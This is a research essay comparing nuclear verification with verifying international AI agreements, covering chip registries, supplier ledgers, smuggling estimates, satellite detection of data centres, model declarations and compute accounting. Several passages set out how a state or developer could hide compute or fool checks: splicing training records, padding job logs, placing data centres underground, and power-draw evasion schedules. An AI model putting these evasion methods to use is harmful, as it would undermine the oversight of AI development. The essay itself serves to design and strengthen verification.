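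The broad reading fits the treaty's wording better, but it gives inspectors a duty they lack adequate means to carry out. Special inspections need the state's consent, and governments expect the IAEA to request them only when it already has credible evidence of a violation. In practice, the agency does not certify the absence of undeclared facilities in a country without the protocol. Even with the protocol, the agency can take a long time to reach that conclusion. For 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 countries that had both agreements in force.

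### Inspecting a site that is not on the list

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site that a state did not declare or that has come under suspicion. Shea (2020), in *On Creating the TPNW Verification System*, writes that the IAEA's current system contains no such inspections, while Baker and the National Research Council count visits under the Additional Protocol as challenge inspections. They are describing the same rules, which allow inspectors to seek access to undeclared places, but only for limited purposes, and let the state offer an alternative.

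The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes further by letting any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless enough members of the executive council vote to stop it. The host can cover sensitive equipment or limit inspectors to rooms picked at random, but it has to satisfy them that it is not hiding anything illegal. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which is not yet in force, would instead require at least 30 of its 51 council members to approve an inspection.

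Inspectors looking for warheads would need access to military bases, and Shea, a former IAEA official, lists that access among the hardest problems. Shea proposes that they arrive unannounced, look around under agreed restrictions and use radiation detectors. They could also bring neutron generators, which split some of the nuclei in plutonium or HEU and so strengthen the signal it gives off. These tools work only at close range, so inspectors could use them to confirm a suspicion about a building but not to search a whole country.

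Random inspections are almost useless because there are so many possible hiding places. If a state hid its reserve in one of 100,000 suitable buildings, 20 random inspections a year for ten years would have a 0.2 percent chance of finding it. If an informant narrowed the search to 50 buildings, 20 inspections would have a 40 percent chance, provided the state could not move the warheads in the meantime.

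Good tips usually come from governments with their own interests. More than ten countries gave the IAEA information about Iran at one point, according to Shea. A government may hesitate to reveal how it learned of a site, but the National Research Council thinks that commercial satellite photographs could often support a request for an inspection instead. Fetter warns that a cheating state could cite several fruitless inspections as proof of its innocence. Fetter also recommends frequent challenge inspections, even in countries that nobody suspects, so that a request does not amount to an accusation.

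A state with something to hide might refuse an inspection. The National Research Council argues that other countries would treat a refusal as an admission of guilt if the evidence against the state were serious. But a refusal can still keep inspectors from getting further evidence, as North Korea's did in 1993.

### The record so far

Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear verification: IAEA safeguards, American and Russian missile treaties, and bans on nuclear tests. In each, the strongest system in wide use has no known major failure, but weaker systems have done worse. Seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors working without the Additional Protocol failed to detect secret facilities in four of them: Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. They also missed weapons-related research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea, but they caught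 North Korea's false declaration.

Checks on declared material have been far more reliable. Baker found no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Their reliability is probably the main reason cheating states built secret facilities instead.

The Additional Protocol has hardly been tested. Iran is the only country known to have pursued nuclear weapons while applying it, though Iran denies having pursued them. Inspectors used the protocol to take samples at three suspected sites there and found processed uranium at all three, which Iran struggled to explain. That was a success, but one case is very weak evidence, because a system that missed nine violations out of ten would still have a one-in-ten chance of catching a single violation.

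Inspectors have also rarely been the first to discover secret nuclear facilities. The IAEA has investigated such facilities in four countries. In Iran, North Korea and Syria it learned of them mainly from foreign intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers from the Security Council. It was told about the Syrian site only after Israel had bombed the building, which the IAEA later judged "very likely" to have been a reactor. The National Research Council credits an Iranian opposition group with exposing the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, but Baker is persuaded by analysts who say that American intelligence had already told the IAEA about it.

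The missile treaties have a good record on a narrower task. Their inspectors visited only declared sites and left the search for secret ones to satellites and spies. The only serious accusation of secret cheating under the three treaties with extensive inspections concerned a banned Russian missile. The United States made the accusation about five years after Russia began developing the missile. Baker tentatively judges the monitoring adequate, because Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years later. The international sensor network that monitors the test bans detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear explosions.

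Baker's main caveat is that the public cannot know about violations that a state has kept secret. Baker expects few of these, because a country that builds nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige has reason to let others know, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors did. But two of the ten countries known to have acquired nuclear weapons, Israel and South Africa, did not promptly announce them.

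The argument from deterrence is weaker for a hidden reserve. A state with 1,000 declared warheads already has its deterrent and prestige, and another 20 are useful as a secret reserve only while they stay secret. None of the systems Baker reviewed had to account for every warhead in a country, so their good record is weak evidence that inspectors would find such a reserve.

### How much certainty is enough

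No method of search can prove that a state has hidden nothing, so governments must decide how much doubt to accept. The Stimson Center's *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons* (2010) proposes that verification should detect "militarily significant violations" with high confidence and early enough for other countries to protect themselves. Under this standard, a few undetected warheads would be acceptable if they could not change the outcome of a conflict.

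Fetter argues that nobody can say in advance how many hidden warheads would matter. One might matter, or 100 might not, depending on how hostile the countries are, what a cheat could gain, and what defences, allies or weapons the others still have. Carlson (2018), in *Verifying the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons and Providing Assurance against Breakout*, likewise leaves each state to decide how much doubt to accept. Each would weigh inspections along with its own intelligence and its trust in the other side.

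Sceptics think deep cuts cannot rest on such judgements. In Fetter's summary of their case, a few warheads are easy to hide and would give their owner an enormous advantage over a country with none. A disarmed state would also know how to build more, so its rivals would never agree to disarm.

The three positions differ more as arsenals shrink. The table compares a reserve of 20 warheads with one of 300, which is roughly the number Russia could hide within the errors of its material accounts. The declared figures cover a country's whole stockpile, including warheads in storage.

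| Declared warheads | With 20 hidden | With 300 hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,520 (1.3% more) | 1,800 (20% more) |
| 200 | 220 (10% more) | 500 (150% more) |
| 0 | 20 (the only arsenal) | 300 (the only arsenal) |

At 1,500 warheads, neither reserve would make much difference. A rival with 1,500 of its own could still retaliate on a devastating scale, so the Stimson Center's standard could be met even if inspectors missed all 300. Fetter's test leads to the same conclusion unless relations are so bad that governments care about any numerical lead. The sceptics' objection is therefore weak at this level, although reaching it would already require Russia to cut its current stockpile by about two-thirds.

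Carlson would make deeper cuts without relying heavily on verification. In 2009 an international commission proposed that the United States and Russia reduce their arsenals to 500 warheads each, which it thought possible by 2025. Carlson argues that even 500 is more than either country needs for a credible deterrent, so the cuts could proceed while inspectors developed their methods.

If two rivals each declare 200 warheads, the effect of cheating depends on where the warheads are. Suppose one rival keeps all of its warheads at 100 known sites, and destroying each site takes two warheads. An attacker with only its declared 200 would use them all to destroy the sites. An attacker with 300 undeclared warheads as well would have 300 left and face no retaliation. If the victim instead kept half of its warheads on submarines at sea, 100 would survive in either case.

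A hidden reserve of 300 warheads would therefore be militarily significant against the first force and much less so against the second. Inspectors would have to detect it reliably in the first case, and the material accounts of a country with Russia's history are not accurate enough for that. Fetter's approach is better than a fixed threshold here because it accounts for the surviving forces, but it depends on relations staying good. Fetter concedes that the possibility of a hidden reserve could undermine confidence if relations worsen, and this is the sceptics' best argument against going as low as 200.

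If all declared warheads were eliminated, even 20 hidden ones would be the only warheads in the world. The Stimson Center's standard also requires early warning. Inspectors might provide it by detecting a new reactor or enrichment plant, but Fetter points out that they could give no timely warning that a state was about to deploy warheads it already had. They would have to find where the warheads were stored, and the record gives little reason to expect that they would. The Stimson Center accepts that high confidence would be hard to achieve, at least at first.

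Fetter nevertheless thinks countries could disarm completely if they came to see cheating as unlikely or unimportant. They might get on as well as the United States, Britain and France did in the 1990s, when none of them worried that the others were hiding bombs. Verified cuts could help build that trust over time, as earlier missile treaties did between Washington and Moscow. But the sceptics are right to doubt complete disarmament between today's rivals.

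Former nuclear powers could also guard against cheating by keeping plutonium cores and other warhead parts in separate, monitored stores. If one country removed its parts, the others would see it and could rebuild their own arsenals, so the cheat would gain no lasting advantage. But each country would want to keep its weapons laboratories and factories, and inspectors would find it harder to tell forbidden work from permitted work. In a crisis, governments might also race to reassemble their warheads before anyone had confirmed a violation.

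## Counting AI chips: what a declaration of computing power could miss

Proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence would require states to declare their AI chips, which raises the same question of whether a declaration is complete. AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Developers use them to create an AI model from large amounts of data, which is called training, and then to run it. One chip draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. The most advanced models need thousands of chips working together in a data centre, which has its own cooling equipment and a large power supply.

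Most public figures on these chips come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the world's computing power from company accounts, analysts' reports and satellite images. According to its *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million of them by late 2025. Nvidia shipped roughly half, and Google the next largest share.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the strictest agreements. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations. States would have to report their chips, and could keep no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023 and 2024, and 16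 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' work into four tasks. (Baker also wrote the 2023 review of nuclear verification.)

| | What inspectors must establish |
|---|---|
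| Declared uses | Models and their outputs came from the computation that the state describes |
| | Models, data and code have the required properties, such as passing a safety test |
| Undeclared uses | Known data centres did no other work |
| | Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules |

Checking declared uses of computing power is like checking that a warhead stockpile declaration is correct, and ruling out undeclared uses is like checking that it is complete. Undeclared work at a known data centre may be hard to detect, but inspectors at least know which building to examine. A hidden data centre is the closest counterpart to a warhead in an unlisted warehouse.

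Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of gathering evidence. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Inspectors can't attach devices to chips in a building they have never entered, so finding hidden data centres depends on people and on tracking chips from the factory onwards.

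Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. A state could hide a smaller operation without breaking the kind of rule they have in mind, but it would break the 16-chip limit.

### The chip balance

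An inspector can draw up an account for chips much like the one for plutonium:

chips not located = chips made − chips retired − chips located

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, give most of the figures, taken from Epoch AI's databases.

| | Chips | Share of chips made |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to Chinese owners as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
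| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |
| In data centres that Epoch AI had identified | 3.0 million | 15% |

If no chips had gone out of service, 17.2 million were in places Epoch AI had not identified. Few of these were deliberately hidden; the project had looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

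This limit is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the other chips are where their owners would say they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies using sales figures, analysts' estimates and news reports, not a physical count. Companies also build data centres abroad and rent chips to one another, so knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is or who uses it. If a large company moved 100,000 of its chips to a secret site, the total of 15.7 million would still include them.

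Epoch AI has since identified many more sites. The *Methodology* for its data-centre database estimates that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. By that interval, 21 to 70 percent had still not been located.

The 15 and 46 percent figures don't show that coverage has tripled, because one is a share of chips and the other a share of computing power. Newer chips are much more powerful, so a site full of them adds more to coverage by computing power than to coverage by number. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Google's main supplier shipped about 800,000 of its chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s.

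### What a 2 percent error could hide

The best margin that the National Research Council expected for plutonium was 2 percent. For chips, the same margin would be:

0.02 × 20,200,000 = 404,000 chips

The missing chips' computing power depends on their model. If they were Nvidia A100s, which date from 2020, they would equal about 127,000 H100s. If they were Google's much newer TPUv7 chips, they would equal about 930,000. A count that omits the models therefore doesn't show total computing power, just as a count of warheads doesn't show how much plutonium each contains.

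Either amount would matter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 SpaceXAI, one of the five leading American developers, was using the equivalent of 615,000 H100s, and Anthropic 1.19 million. With the equivalent of a million H100s, a developer could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, at the same time.

Outside estimates are not yet accurate to 2 percent. Most of the 90 percent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have an upper bound about twice the lower bound. In March 2026, after Amazon disclosed more about its sales, Epoch AI cut its estimate for one Amazon chip, Trainium2, from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*. That correction was nearly three times the 2 percent margin. An earlier revision raised the estimated computing power of Google's chips by 36 percent but their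 number by only 5 percent, mainly because Google had switched to newer models sooner than Epoch AI had assumed.

An inspector with access to the manufacturers' records should be able to count chips far more accurately than Epoch AI, which has to estimate the number from revenue and prices. The manufacturers know how many chips they shipped. Finished chips are also separate objects with serial numbers, whereas plutonium can stick to the inside of pipes. The 2 percent margin is useful for comparison with plutonium, but no physical limit prevents a more accurate count of chips.

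The cut-off date would cause more problems for chips than it does for plutonium. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If that growth were steady, about 7 percent of all the computing power ever sold would have been sold in the past month. Two accurate declarations with cut-off dates a month apart would therefore differ by more than three times the 2 percent margin. Chips can also spend weeks or months between delivery and installation, so the declaration would have to cover warehouses and server factories as well as data centres.

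Fast growth makes chip retirements less important, at least for now. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales estimates puts a typical chip's life at three to six years. At the same steady growth rate, chips more than three years old would account for about 6 percent of the computing power ever sold, and chips more than six years old for less than half a percent. A state could still hide working chips by claiming to have scrapped them, much as it could hide plutonium by overstating its waste, so inspectors would need to watch the chips being destroyed or see the remains.

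### Production ledgers

Nuclear archaeologists can check a reactor's records against its graphite. For chips, the nearest equivalent is to compare the accounts of different suppliers.

A factory makes many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon typically 30 centimetres across, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. In a step called advanced packaging, another plant joins the finished processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a very fast type of memory. Each model of chip needs a known area of wafer, amount of packaging and number of memory stacks. An inspector who knows how much of any one of these three a company used can therefore estimate how many chips it made.

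A hypothetical factory processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 chips on each, or 600,000 chips in all, some of them faulty. The owner reports that 70 percent, or 420,000, worked. If 75 percent, or 450,000, really worked, the owner could hide 30,000. An inspector with only the wafer records could not easily tell, because the share of working chips varies. But if each chip needs eight stacks of memory, the hidden chips need 240,000 stacks. The memory company should have a record of selling them, and the packaging plant a record of attaching them. The owner would have to get both to falsify their records, or buy the parts secretly.

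The industry is concentrated enough to make this practical. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips and dominates their packaging. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that etch the finest patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and that governments could halt production if monitoring failed. They consider a secret factory for leading chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

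Epoch AI published a rough version of these ledgers in May 2026. According to the *Methodology* for its component estimates, Epoch AI estimates the supply of wafers from TSMC's revenue, packaging from reported capacity, and memory from suppliers' statements and the size of the market. It then calculates how much of each component the known chip sales should have used, allowing for manufacturing delays and unsold stock. Comparing the two could expose a large error in the sales figures but probably not a 2 percent one, because the supply figures are also estimates and a moderate surplus of wafers could have gone into the smartphone chips that TSMC also makes.

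The method would be harder to apply to China's own production. Huawei, which made roughly 6 percent of the world's AI chips in 2025, relies on a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls limit its access to TSMC. Memory is its main bottleneck. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Inspectors could therefore use a memory ledger to estimate the most chips Huawei could have made. But as more of that memory comes from Chinese factories, they would be checking one Chinese company's records against another's, and the Chinese government could influence both.

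### How smuggled chips disappear from the count

A perfect count of the chips produced would not show where they went. The best evidence on where chips go comes from research on smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 466,000 chips into China by the end of 2025. These chips have the computing power of about 660,000 H100s (90 percent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) and would make up about a third of China's total computing power.

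The estimate combines two methods. One starts with indictments and news investigations, which allege the diversion of chips equal to nearly 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI adjusts this figure for false allegations, failed deliveries and undiscovered cases. The other method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each sells. The two give central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

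This agreement is only moderately reassuring, because some cases appear in both sets of evidence and both methods require guessing how much smuggling investigators missed. An observed 300,000 would imply a total of 375,000 if investigators had detected 80 percent of the smuggling, but 3 million if they had detected 10 percent. Epoch AI's range for the detection rate is about that wide.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how chips can go missing after an apparently ordinary sale. According to a Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000, or 37 percent of the imports, unaccounted for. Nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did.

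In a larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed many of them on to China. In both cases, the production and sales records could have accurately recorded each chip and its buyer without showing where the chip ended up. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for Chinese owners, so its database probably attributes some of those chips to companies that no longer have them.

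The 466,000 smuggled chips are 2.3 percent of the 20.2 million made, slightly more than the 404,000 in the earlier calculation. An inspector who relied on totals accurate to 2 percent could therefore barely have noticed them. Visits to data centres would have been more useful, since a count of equipment on site revealed the gap at Megaspeed. A registry of serial numbers would also help, because inspectors could trace any chip they found in the wrong place to its last declared owner.

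Smuggling is an imperfect guide to how a state would cheat. Smugglers have to advertise to find customers, which is how reporters came across them. A government hiding its own chips could avoid the black market and use its customs service to conceal the transfer. But it would face inspectors with more rights than journalists or export officials have today.

### Finding a hidden data centre

A large data centre is much easier to find than a store of warheads because it gives off so much heat. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of different sizes, using about 1 kilowatt per H100. The last column of the table shows how long each site would take to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations that Scher and colleagues propose. These times are based on each H100 running at half its maximum speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the low numerical precision now common in training.

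| H100-equivalents | Power | Signs visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, unusual on a small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning; everything fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months |

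A 10-megawatt data centre building might cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A row of towers beside such a small building therefore stands out. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

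Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit rests on this single analysis. The test also measured how often the program recognised a data centre but did not measure how often it mistook something else for one. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads.

Epoch AI's experience suggests that finding a site is harder than studying it. Its researchers usually start with a company announcement, a news report or a third-party database, and then look for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation in satellite images. A state would not announce a secret site. Some sites are hard to recognise even when nobody is hiding them. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI also warns that it may be missing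 many sites below 100 megawatts, which is ten times the size at which the classifier began to fail.

Once researchers have found a site, they can estimate its size from the number and type of cooling units. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a Chinese data centre with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, whose chips may belong to the technology company ByteDance. Epoch AI expects its estimates of a site's power to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80 percent of the time. For a site declared at 100,000 H100-equivalents, that is not accurate enough to rule out another 20,000, so inspectors would have to go inside and count the chips.

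The amount of computing power at the 10-megawatt limit also depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *Data centers* implies that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre, has about 11,800 H100-equivalents for every 10 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* implies only about 4,800 at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. As chips become more efficient, a state can put more computing power into a building that satellites are likely to miss.

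Other sensors have similar limits. An electricity company would notice the steady load of a 10-megawatt site, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw similar steady loads. The owner could also generate power on site. Chips in a training run exchange most of their data inside the building, so intercepting outside communications would reveal little. Vibration sensors might confirm a suspected underground site but would have to be close to it.

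All of this is harder if the owner is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that a wealthy state could in principle put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, though satellites would probably detect the construction or maintenance work. They think it would be easier to hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

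Most of the limits in current proposals are below the cluster size that satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that regulate clusters by speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for anything above 10¹⁷ calculations a second and ban anything above 10¹⁹. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher. Measured at the same low precision as in the table, the licensing limits are about 50 and 500 H100-equivalents, and the bans start at about 5,000 and 50,000. Only the 50,000 limit is clearly above the 10,000 that satellites can usually detect, and it is still within the range where concealment might work.

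### How far the nuclear comparison holds

In some respects, chips would be easier to account for than fissile material. Only a handful of manufacturers make them, and most were produced in the past few years, whereas an account of fissile material has to go back to reactors that started up in 1944. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chip designs are commercially sensitive, but serial numbers don't reveal them. States could therefore list every chip, or commit to a secret list as they might for warheads, and inspectors could check a random sample.

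A hidden chip is also useful only while it is running. A warhead can deter or threaten while in storage, but a secret training run needs power, cooling and maintenance for days or months. Teague and colleagues note that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. The staff who deal with such failures are potential whistleblowers.

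The biggest disadvantage is that computing leaves no lasting physical record comparable to the isotopes in a reactor's graphite. No established test would show an inspector how many calculations a chip or an empty data centre had performed, or how many chips the data centre had once held. The supplier ledgers could be falsified, so governments would have to preserve them before anyone had a reason to do so.

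Chips are also spread among many legitimate users. The world has about 12,000 warheads, all held by a few governments, and more than 20 million AI chips, most of them in commercial use. Undeclared chips found on a truck might belong to a small company that forgot to declare them, whereas an undeclared warhead would be evidence of a violation in itself.

The short life of chips should eventually reduce the problem. If inspectors controlled all new production, the only undeclared chips would be those hidden before the agreement began. Most of these would wear out within about six years, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. Leading chips drop out of the most advanced training even sooner, after a median of 3.9 years by Epoch AI's estimate, but they are replaced while they still work because newer chips are better value. An old hidden cluster would therefore remain competitive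 for longer under an agreement that held back everyone else's computing.

Inspectors will probably need to worry about smaller amounts of computing power over time, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer calculations, and newer techniques allow training across scattered groups of chips. Improved warhead designs similarly reduce the plutonium needed per warhead, but the 3 to 5 kg range considered for North Korea changes the number of possible warheads by less than a factor of two. The change for AI could be much larger. Suppose a state hides 10,000 chips and half of them fail within five years, while better methods cut the computing power needed for a dangerous model to a tenth. The remaining 5,000 chips could then do as much as 50,000 could have done at the start.

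## Declarations of AI models and training runs

Even with a complete register of AI chips, inspectors would not know which models those chips had trained, so an agreement might also require developers to declare their models and training runs. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests requiring developers to report every AI system both during and after training, and to make a cryptographic commitment to every checkpoint (a snapshot of the model saved during training). Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as do Scher and colleagues.

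### Why models are harder to count than chips

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and is easy to copy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes links of 100 gigabits per second as typical at the edge of a data centre. One such link could send out a one-terabyte model in about 80 seconds. The original would stay in place, so an inspector checking it would find nothing missing.

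Inspectors can check a stock of plutonium, warheads or chips by adding what was produced and subtracting what was removed, but this method does not work for AI models. A developer can add to its stock by copying a model, without any training. A state that dismantles a warhead can present the plutonium, but a developer that deletes a model can show only an empty disk, which is no evidence about copies elsewhere.

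It is also unclear what counts as one model. A training run can leave many checkpoints, some of them usable models. Developers can also fine-tune a finished model, training it a little further on new data, to produce a variant with a small fraction of the original computation. A hash of the weights works as a serial number for one exact file, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so an inspector could not use it to recognise an altered copy.

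Baker and colleagues conclude that computing is the easiest AI resource to account for. Data and algorithms take up very little space, and electricity has many other uses, whereas AI chips are specialised and bulky. An account of computation therefore comes closest to a material balance, but it sets only an upper limit on what a developer could have trained. A total of 3 × 10²⁵ calculations could have trained three models using 10²⁵ each or thirty using 10²⁴ each.

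### What developers can prove about a declared model

In principle, a developer could give a zero-knowledge proof that it trained a model exactly as declared. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) judge that this would take too much computation to be practical for large language models. Their method proves only that a finished model, fixed by a commitment, achieves a stated result on a set of test sequences. For the operations the method covers, generating a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. These times do not depend on how long the training lasted, because the proof does not cover the training.

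An inspector can check a model's history with less computation by repeating only part of the training. The developer keeps its checkpoints, and the inspector picks pairs of neighbouring ones at random. She repeats the training between them on a computer that both sides trust and compares the results. *OVIG* (2026) presents a method of this kind that compares gradients, the values used to calculate each update to the weights, and tolerates small numerical differences.

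Those differences arise because AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in another order can give a slightly different answer. Cankaya (2026) studied inference, the running of a finished model, in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. Repeated runs matched bit for bit as long as the type of chip, the software and the number of requests processed together stayed the same. The exceptions came from a few software routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Outside those cases, an inspector who has the settings can treat any mismatch as a failed test. The experiments did not cover training, where an inspector may still have to accept approximate matches.

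A dishonest developer could pass such tests by joining the records of two different training runs and presenting them as one. Only the segment at the join would be wrong, and a random sample would probably miss it. The developer could also write "training" code that reads finished weights out of the data instead of computing them. Baker and colleagues suggest making the starting weights and the order of the data verifiably random, and checking that each checkpoint has memorised the most recent training data. Researchers have tested these defences only to a limited extent.

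Even if these tests worked perfectly, they would cover only declared models. An undeclared model produces no proofs, just as the undeclared warhead W-05 produced no updates.

### Accounting for the computation instead

Training a large model from scratch requires a great deal of computation, so inspectors can look for an undeclared run by examining how the chips were used. This is called compute accounting. For a known cluster, it works roughly as follows.

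1. The operator logs every job, including the code, the data, the chips and the time they took, and commits to the logs.
2. Inspectors re-run a random sample of the jobs to check that they happened as described.
3. They estimate how much computation the cluster did, or could have done, in the period and subtract the declared jobs.
4. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, no such run took place on that cluster.

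*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that the last step is hard to establish with most methods of classifying what chips are doing. The sampling in the second step is much easier. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. This probability stays the same however many records there are.

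An operator can free up computing capacity for hidden work by exaggerating its declared work. It might list the same job twice, or submit code padded with useless calculations that it never performed. Inspectors can look for near-duplicates. Baker and colleagues think padding would be harder to detect and suggest using software to search the code for it.

### What a 5 percent error could hide

A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 H100 chips runs for 90 days and uses, on average, 40 percent of its peak speed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the standard formula, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the share used, the number of seconds and the number of chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at 16-bit precision, so the total is:

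10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 × 10,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ calculations

If inspectors can account for this total only to within 5 percent, the amount they could miss is:

0.05 × 3.1 × 10²⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ calculations

The size of training run that matters depends on the rule. Scher and colleagues propose banning runs above 10²⁴ calculations and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The European Union's threshold for its strictest rules on AI models is 10²⁵.

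| Limit | Share of the cluster's total | Could a 5 percent error hide a run this large? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² (approval and monitoring) | 0.03% | Yes |
| 10²⁴ (proposed ban) | 3.2% | Yes |
| 10²⁵ (EU threshold) | 32% | No |

At the lower precision assumed earlier for hidden data centres, the chips would be about twice as fast, so the hidden amount would double to 3.1 × 10²⁴. This is still between the proposed ban and the EU threshold.

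Bigger clusters need more accurate accounts, because the same percentage error can hide a larger training run. If about 64,000 H100s ran at 40 percent utilization for 90 days, a 5 percent error would be enough to hide a run of 10²⁵ calculations, the EU threshold. If SpaceXAI used its estimated 615,000 H100-equivalents in the same way, a 5 percent error could hide almost 10²⁶ calculations, nearly ten times the threshold.

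Keeping the error to only 5 percent would also be hard, because inspectors would have to know the 40 percent figure to within 2 percentage points. Baker and colleagues note that actual use can be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 90 percent of a chip's peak, depending on the work, the hardware and the software, and they describe about 50 percent as common in training. If the operator declared the full 3.1 × 10²⁵ calculations as one run at 40 percent, but its engineers reached 50 percent, the run would have needed only 17.3 million of the cluster's 21.6 million chip-hours. The other 4.3 million would be enough for a secret run of 7.8 × 10²⁴ calculations.

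Inspectors could cautiously assume that every operator reaches 50 percent efficiency, but then an honest operator that reached only 40 percent would appear to be hiding a fifth of its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators become more efficient, or using sensors to check what the chips are doing.

### Sensors and network monitors in 2026

The simplest sensor is a power meter, since every calculation uses energy. But the energy per calculation varies with the numbers involved, the precision and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips. They calculated that, in the worst case, even a perfect meter could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of everything the machine could do at full speed. The figure can exceed 100 percent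 because hidden work may use a faster, less precise number format than the declared work. An evasion schedule they tested could hide at least 41 percent.

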